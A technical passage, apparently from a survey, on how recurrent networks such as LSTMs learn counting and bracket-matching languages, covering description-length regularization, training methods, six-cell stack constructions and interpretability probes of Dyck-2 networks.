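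The training strings came from a process that adds another a and b with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops. Only about 3% of such strings have n of 10 or more, and the largest n among 1,000 strings was 21. Lan and colleagues picked the best network by its loss on validation strings with n from 22 to 71. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, which means its count was too low, as it would be with a leak. Because this failure comes just past the validation range, it suggests that the selection found a network whose errors were only just small enough for the validation strings.

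More data of this kind would not have changed much. The grid went up to 10,000 training strings, and with these probabilities, using ten times as many would raise the largest expected n by only about six.

They then tested whether the exact network is an optimum of the usual objectives by moving each network's weights along two random directions and recording the lowest loss. The penalties below have a strength of 0.1.

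| Objective | Exact network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

On cross-entropy alone, the exact network has a slightly higher loss than a network that trained without early stopping and overfitted the 1,000-string sample. With L1 or L2 regularization, the exact network's loss is much higher than the trained network's, and some small changes to its weights would reduce it.

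Even with weights much smaller than 127 and 254, the exact network would incur a substantial L2 penalty. A single forget-gate bias of 17.4, just enough for the gate to round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, would add 30 to the L2 objective at a strength of 0.1. At a strength of 0.00001, it would still add 0.003, more than the difference in cross-entropy between the networks.

### Rewarding short descriptions

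The last row of the table uses the minimum description length principle (MDL), which adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data using the network. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, with a shorter code for small whole numbers. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.737, or 737/1000, takes 43. L2 ranks them the other way round, with a penalty of 16,129 for 127 and 0.54 for 0.737.

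Under this objective the exact network scores better than the trained one, and the search found no better point nearby. But the search is weak evidence that the exact network is an optimum, because the network has 108 weights and the search covered only a flat slice through two random directions. One better point in such a slice proves that a network is not an optimum, as it did for L1 and L2, but finding none proves little. Almost any small move turns simple fractions into complicated ones, so a wrong network with simple weights would probably look like an optimum too. The comparison of totals, 3,920 against 5,880, is better evidence, although part of the gap arises because gradient descent never lands on simple fractions, whatever the network has learned.

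A follow-up, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025), extended the idea to six tasks: a^n b^n, a^n b^n c^n, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested addition formulas and a fragment of English. It used free-form recurrent networks rather than LSTMs. Units in these networks can have different activation functions and almost any wiring. Description length has no usable gradient, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, mutates them and retains the better ones. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, and the starting population included an exact network.

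The table gives each selected network's size in bits and, in brackets, how far its test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Exact network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |

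With the MDL objective, the search kept networks the same size as the exact network, but with the other objectives it replaced them with larger and worse ones. Gradient descent also drifted away from exact weights on these three tasks. On Dyck-1, the test loss started 0.8% above the optimum and rose to 1.0% above it without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

These scores reveal little about performance on long strings. The Dyck-1 test contained only strings of up to 10 symbols. The a^n b^n test went far beyond the training range but weighted each string by its probability, and strings with n of 73 or more have a combined probability below one in a hundred billion. A network that failed from n = 73 onward, as the best trained LSTM did, could therefore score almost perfectly.

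Because the exact network was in the population from the start, the experiment mainly tested whether each objective keeps a solution that the search already has. There is some evidence that the search can find one too, since the exact Dyck-1 network itself came from an earlier genetic search under MDL. MDL doesn't always keep exactness, either. On the English fragment it chose a network of 414 bits over the exact one of 870, and the smaller network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred in the test. Abudy and colleagues name the lack of a gradient as the method's main limitation and call for differentiable substitutes. (*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes up description-length objectives for transformers.)

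### A better optimiser with the same objective

Lan and colleagues argue that the training objective is at fault and that more thorough training would not help. An older result casts doubt on this as a general claim. In 2002, Gers and colleagues trained two-cell LSTMs on a^n b^n c^n, with n from 1 to 10, using either gradient descent or a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from a stream of noisy evidence. It updates them after every symbol and scales each update by a running estimate of their remaining uncertainty.

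| Training method | Average largest n | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 28 | 52 |
| Kalman filter, one setting | 434 | 2,743 |
| Kalman filter, another setting | not given | 10,000 |

The last network handled every n up to 10,000, the largest value tested, after training on strings of at most 30 symbols. If its output tolerates at most one step of error, its upward and downward steps must have matched to within a few parts in 10,000, and its leak could not have exceeded a few hundred-millionths. Both methods minimise squared error on the same strings, so the objective alone can't explain the difference.

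The Kalman filter was not reliable, however. Depending on the setting, between 20% and 100% of runs learned the training strings, and Gers and colleagues report that learning usually happened early or never. The 10,000 is also the best single result from several settings with ten networks each. Counting was easier for these LSTMs than for a standard one in one respect, because their cells did not squash the candidate and so the steps did not depend on a saturated tanh, but the forget gate still had to saturate.

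### Do the two explanations compete?

In the counter account, exact counting is a short program, and ordinary training misses it because the loss does not depend on the program's length. In the integrator account, an exact counter requires finely tuned values, and training misses them because nearby values work equally well on short strings.

For a linear or ReLU cell, the two explanations are nearly the same. Exact counting requires U to be exactly 1, a single value on a continuous scale. In Lan and colleagues' encoding, a weight of 1 takes 7 bits and a weight of 0.9999 takes 59, so description length favors 1. The integrator account explains why the data can't single out this value, and the counter account suggests that adding description length to the objective could lead training to it.

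Rounding makes the exact solutions fill a large region instead of a point, so an exact LSTM does not have to be finely tuned. Training rarely reaches this region because it is far from the usual starting weights, the loss is nearly flat on the way there, and weight penalties push the weights in the opposite direction. To explain this, the integrator account needs the details of the gate as well as the general fragility of line attractors.

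The explanations suggest different remedies. If the data are the problem, an ordinary loss with much longer training strings should shrink the leak. The results for linear cells trained on 2, 4 and 8 symbols fit this prediction, but Lan and colleagues did not test it in their grid because they used only short strings. If the objective is the problem, longer strings should only postpone the failure, and a preference for simple weights should remove it even when the strings are short. The Kalman-filter result doesn't fit neatly with either remedy, since it came from short strings and an ordinary squared error.

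Recent work avoids the difficulty by keeping the unbounded quantity out of the network. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to read, write and move on an external grid by imitating an expert's step-by-step actions. Controllers trained to add numbers of up to 3 digits made no errors in tests with 5,000-digit numbers. The researchers extracted discrete rules from the trained controllers and proved that those rules match the expert's on inputs of any length. For the neural controllers themselves, the proof also needs stability assumptions, which the researchers checked empirically. Ordinary gradient descent was enough, but the controller only had to distinguish a handful of internal states, which a network can keep well apart, whereas a single LSTM counter cell has no mechanism for correcting a count of 1.98 to 2.

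## What happens when there are two kinds of bracket?

When strings contain two types of bracket, a network can count perfectly and still give wrong answers. Brackets in Dyck-2 must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, and counts don't record that order.

### What the counts leave out

A recogniser with one count per type accepts `([)]`, which belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2. It can't distinguish `([` from `[(`, because each leaves both counts at 1.

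Remembering the last symbol as well as the counts helps on short strings. After an opening bracket, only the bracket that just opened may close. After a closing bracket, the counts determine which type may close next, as long as the brackets still open are all of one type. This method first fails on strings such as `([()` and `[(()`. Both end in the same symbol and leave one bracket of each type open, but the next closing bracket must be square in the first and round in the second. A device with two counts and the last symbol would be guaranteed to match the brackets correctly in 36 of the 40 valid strings with six symbols, and it would do worse on deeper ones.

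At depth 10 there are 1,024 possible lists of open brackets, but only 11 possible pairs of counts. Adding counters allows a machine to handle greater depths, but not unlimited depth, because the number of lists doubles with each level and eventually exceeds the number of configurations the machine can reach. The same limit prevents counter machines from recognising palindromes. A recogniser for Dyck-2 has to store the whole list in order, since each entry determines which closing bracket will be valid later.

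### The same strings with different targets

Suzgun and colleagues generated their Shuffle-2 strings from the same grammar as their Dyck-2 strings and used four hidden units for both languages. Only the sets of symbols that the network had to predict were different. The LSTMs scored as follows over ten runs:

| Targets | 2–50 symbols, median | 2–50 symbols, best | 52–100 symbols, median | 52–100 symbols, best |
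|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle-2 | 100% | 100% | 99.35% | 99.98% |
| Dyck-2 | 31.29% | 48.24% | 0.20% | 1.46% |

On Dyck-2, even the best run got only 52% of its training strings right, so these networks failed to learn the rule even at the lengths they were trained on. The LSTM's advantage over the GRU also shrank. Its medians were still higher than the GRU's 25.08% and 0.05%, but the best GRU scores, 49.06% and 1.56%, were slightly above the best LSTM scores. In the plots of one LSTM, the cell states repeated a regular pattern on a repetitive string and rose and fell in a complicated way on a nested one. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a complex counting strategy that doesn't work.

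LSTMs can score well above 48% on this task. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained LSTMs that got 99.5% on strings of up to 50 symbols. They tried about 56 combinations of settings and averaged the best five, which raises the score somewhat, but they also report good results with as few as eight units. They suggest that more extensive tuning explains the difference from the 48% result. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, their LSTMs averaged 75.1%.

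They also followed every continuation that one trained LSTM allowed, up to length 10. This produced exactly the 1,619 valid Dyck-2 strings. A network that stored only a count for each bracket type and the last symbol would have added invalid strings such as `([())]` or missed valid ones, so this LSTM must have stored something about the order of the brackets.

### What bracket completion measures

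Some experiments use an easier task, in which the next symbol is always a closing bracket and the network only has to choose its type. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, used a million strings of 100 symbols, half of them for training. An LSTM with 50 units chose the wrong type only 0.38% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, though. Each string also has 50 closing brackets, so if the errors were independent, about one string in six would contain at least one.

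Sennhauser and Berwick froze the trained networks, then trained decoders to recover earlier symbols from the states h and c. In a network with 20 units, the decoder misidentified the type of the fourth-to-last symbol less than 1.8% of the time if that bracket was still open, and 33% of the time if it belonged to a part of the string that had already closed. About ten symbols back, it could not recover the closed parts. The networks had therefore learned to keep the open brackets and discard the rest, as a stack does.

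Depth was harder to recover. With 50 units, the decoder's estimate was off by 1.34 on average. But bracket completion never requires a network to detect whether the depth is zero, so training did little to favor an exact record of depth. Next-symbol prediction does require detecting zero depth, and Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered the depth perfectly from the cell state of a Dyck-2 LSTM trained on that task. Their decoder also had a hidden layer, which may have helped.

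The networks generalised poorly. In one test, Sennhauser and Berwick trained them only on examples in which 2, 6, 10 and so on symbols separated the closing bracket from its partner, then tested the distances in between. For networks with 10 units, the error rate was 5.4 times as high on the skipped distances as on the trained ones. When they skipped every other nesting depth instead, it was 5.9 times as high, and training only on short distances or shallow nesting worked much worse. Sennhauser and Berwick conclude that the networks had learned a statistical approximation. The results rule out an exact stack, which would handle a distance of 4 as well as 2 or 6, but they don't rule out an approximate stack that works best on the distances it was trained on.

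Predicting only the last closing bracket of a string is easier still. Just before that bracket, only one bracket is open, so one of the two counts is 1 and the other is 0. The network doesn't even need to count, because a complete string has an even number of round brackets. If the number seen so far is odd, the missing bracket is round, and otherwise it is square. The network can track this with a single bit that flips at every round bracket. Suzgun and colleagues trained a four-unit LSTM on this task, and it reached perfect accuracy within a couple of passes through the data. As they acknowledge, this is not evidence of a stack.

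### A stack in six cells

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, define Dyck-(k,m) as the set of balanced strings with k bracket types and a nesting depth of at most m. With two types and a maximum depth of three, there are 15 possible lists of open brackets, including the empty one. A network could give each list its own unit, but with a maximum depth of ten it would need 2,047 units.

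Their LSTM instead divides the list into m slots, with the oldest open bracket in slot 1. For two types, each slot has two cells, which hold 10 for a round bracket, 01 for a square one and 00 if the slot is empty. Three slots take six cells. The cell state c holds every slot, but the output gates let only the top occupied slot through to the hidden state h. The gates read h, so they can tell where the top is. If it is slot j, they do the following:

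| Gate | Opening bracket | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 1 everywhere | 1 below slot j, 0 from slot j up |
| Input | 1 at slot j + 1 only | 0 everywhere |
| Output | 1 from slot j + 1 up | 1 from slot j − 1 up |

On an opening bracket, the candidate offers the new bracket to all the slots, and the input gate admits it only to the first empty one. On a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot. The string `([()])` gives

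```
symbol          (     [     (     )     ]     )
slot 3         00    00    10    00    00    00
slot 2         00    01    01    01    00    00
slot 1         10    10    10    10    10    00
shown in h      1     2     3     2     1    none
```

where the last row is the number of the slot that h shows. The output layer reads the type of that bracket and allows it to close. If h is all zeros, the string may end, and if slot 3 is showing, no further bracket may open.

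With more bracket types, a binary code needs fewer cells than one cell per type in each slot. Each slot stores every bit of the code along with its opposite, because otherwise weights that respond to the 1 in 01 would also respond to 11. With a few extra cells, the total for k types and depth m is 3m⌈log k⌉ − m, with logarithms to base 2. For two types and depth three this is again 6. For 32 types and depth three it is 42, compared with 96 for one cell per type in each slot. No method can do much better, because there are k^m full lists to tell apart, which takes m log k bits. If each unit holds a fixed number of bits, the number of units must grow in proportion to m log k.

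Like an exact counter, the construction needs saturated gates, but it tolerates far more leak. A bracket that stays open for 1,000 steps keeps half its stored value if the leak is 0.0007. An exact counter needs a leak below 0.000002 to count a^500 b^500 to within half a step.

### What training finds at limited depth

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units given by their formula, for 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.0001 on strings up to twice the maximum training length. For the larger languages, training covered only a small fraction of the possible lists, so the networks hadn't memorised each one. The experiment checked only the predictions, so the networks may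 have stored the lists in some way other than in slots.

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared strings of any depth with strings of depth at most 10, training separate LSTMs for each case on strings of up to 50 symbols:

| Language | 52–100 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, depth ≤ 10 | 102–150 symbols, depth ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 75.1% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| Dyck-3 | 54.0% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
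| Dyck-4 | 50.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

Depth evidently causes more of the trouble than length does, although accuracy also falls with length when the depth is limited.

Takashiro and colleagues got worse results with 30 bracket types. Their LSTM failed on strings only a little longer than those it was trained on. They trained linear decoders to recover each open bracket from the frozen networks' states, then tested them on strings of 2,560 symbols. The standard networks mostly kept only the top bracket, or lost brackets that had been open for a long time. The 10,000 training strings contained at most 400,000 symbols in total, a fiftieth of what Hewitt and colleagues used, and the long test strings followed a repetitive pattern, unlike the random training strings. Either difference could explain the worse results. They did much better with a design that updates its state several times per symbol,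 and an LSTM with an added feed-forward layer was competitive as the core of that design.

### A program with slots

To extend the counter account to Dyck-2, we need a program with more variables. One candidate follows the six-cell network:

```
at the start        Top = 0, all slots empty
opening bracket b   Top = Top + 1,  Slot(Top) = b
closing bracket     Slot(Top) = empty,  Top = Top - 1
```

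In another program, slot 1 always holds the newest bracket, and the older ones move to later slots. Hewitt and colleagues use this layout for a simple recurrent network. The two programs give the same output on every string, but interchange interventions can distinguish them if the source and target have different depths. Suppose the source has read `[(` and the target has read `(((`. In the first program, copying slot 1 turns the target's list into `[((`, which closes with `))]`. In the second, the source's square bracket is in slot 2, and copying that slot gives `([(`, which closes with `)])`.

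Researchers have to guess a network's layout before they can test it, and their first guess can be wrong. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace, and tested this by swapping the subspaces' contents with a version of distributed alignment search. The swaps always worked in networks with 1,024 units and never in those with 48 or 64, although the small networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. A second guess, that the networks stored pairs of neighbouring symbols, also failed on the small networks.

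The researchers then noticed that the small networks' gates closed gradually over the sequence, so their third guess was that all the positions share the same directions but each uses a different scale. Swaps based on this layout worked 83% and 87% of the time in the two smallest sizes. Repeating a sequence returns the oldest symbol first, whereas a stack returns the newest first, so Dyck-2 networks may work differently. But the experiment shows that a failed slot swap wouldn't prove that a network has no list.

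### Separate states or a nested code

The integrator account has to explain how a continuous state can hold an ordered list. The network could have a separate stable state for each list, spaced far enough apart that small errors shrink over time. Hewitt and colleagues' simple recurrent network works like this, because it passes every slot through a steep squashing function at each step, which pushes the values back to 0 or 1. Their LSTM has no such correction. With a forget gate of 1, a cell keeps its value, so a slot that has slipped to 0.9 stays at 0.9.

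The other possibility is a nested code, which packs the whole list into one number. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a version based on Siegelmann and Sontag's. An opening bracket divides the number v by 4, then adds 1/4 if it is round or 3/4 if it is square. A closing bracket undoes this, with 4v − 1 for round and 4v − 3 for square. On `([()])`, the values are

```
symbol      (       [        (         )        ]       )
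v         0.25   0.8125   0.4531    0.8125    0.25      0
```

A value above 0.5 means the top bracket is square, a lower positive value means it is round, and zero means no brackets are open. The value now preserves order, since `([` gives 0.8125 and `[(` gives 0.4375.

Each opening bracket shrinks the record of the older ones, so precision limits how deeply brackets can nest. Every bracket takes two binary digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 digits of precision, enough for 12 brackets. Errors also grow by a factor of 4 with each closing bracket, much as in the halving network for a^n b^n. An error of 0.001 at depth 5 becomes 0.256 after four closing brackets, enough to make a round bracket at the bottom look like a square one.

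An LSTM cell is also poorly suited to this code. Its forget gate can divide the old value by 4 but can't multiply it by 4, because a gate never exceeds 1. The increase would have to come from the candidate, which depends on the cell only through the squashed hidden state. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) includes a hand-designed network with a working stack, but that network needs an added unit that computes the remainder after division by 3.

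### Longer strings and deeper strings

These mechanisms predict different failures:

| Mechanism | Longer strings, same depth | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|
| Slots, saturated gates | no errors | sudden failure when the slots run out |
| Slots that leak | loses brackets that stay open too long | the same sudden failure |
| One stable state per list | no errors | failure where no state exists for the list |
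| Nested code | errors build up if the scaling is inexact | loses the oldest brackets first |

Suppose the scaling is inexact, and closing a bracket multiplies v by 4.01 instead of 4. If a round bracket stays open while `()` repeats inside it, its stored value drifts from 0.25 to above 0.5 after 74 pairs, and the network then predicts a closing square bracket. Long strings can therefore make a nested code fail even at depth 2.

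The results at fixed depth are consistent with more than one mechanism. The loss of long-open brackets in Takashiro and colleagues' probes fits leaky slots, but inexact scaling could also produce it. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of depth up to 15 and tested them on depths 16 to 20, without exceeding the training lengths, and accuracy declined gradually. A network with exactly 15 slots should fail on nearly every string of depth 16, so the result counts against a sharp limit at the training depth. But averaging several networks with limits at different depths would also give a gradual decline. Takashiro and colleagues tested networks trained at depth 5 on strings of depth up to 10, and the standard designs again did worse than their own design.

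The position of errors within each string would be more informative than the average score. A network that runs out of slots should get the newest brackets wrong, just after the depth passes the network's limit. A network with a nested code should make its first errors later, when the oldest brackets close.

### Tests on the state itself

No published study appears to have run interchange interventions or a fixed-point analysis on an LSTM trained on Dyck-2. Bhattamishra and colleagues came closest to finding the stack. Their classifiers read its top ten elements from h, even on strings longer than those in training. But they trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, which rewarded the LSTM for making the stack readable. A network trained only to predict brackets might not store the stack in that form. The classifiers also don't show that the network uses the information they read.

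*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) measures which input symbols jointly affect a Dyck-2 LSTM's output. The interactions matched the bracket rules perfectly with one baseline input, but the result depended on the baseline, and the method doesn't alter the stored state. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) altered the stored state by removing the direction that carried depth, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. But Singh tested transformers trained on counter languages, which require tracking only depth. Removing a depth direction wouldn't reveal how a network stores the order of two bracket types.

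A fixed-point analysis could start with Dyck-(2,3) and treat `()` as a neutral word. It would need to examine only the seven of the 15 lists that leave room for another pair. If each list has its own stable state, every eigenvalue over the pair should be well below 1. In the LSTM's slots, each occupied cell should have an eigenvalue near 1 for the pair and for each bracket alone. A nested code would also have an eigenvalue near 1 for the pair, but about 1/4 for the opening bracket and 4 for the closing one.
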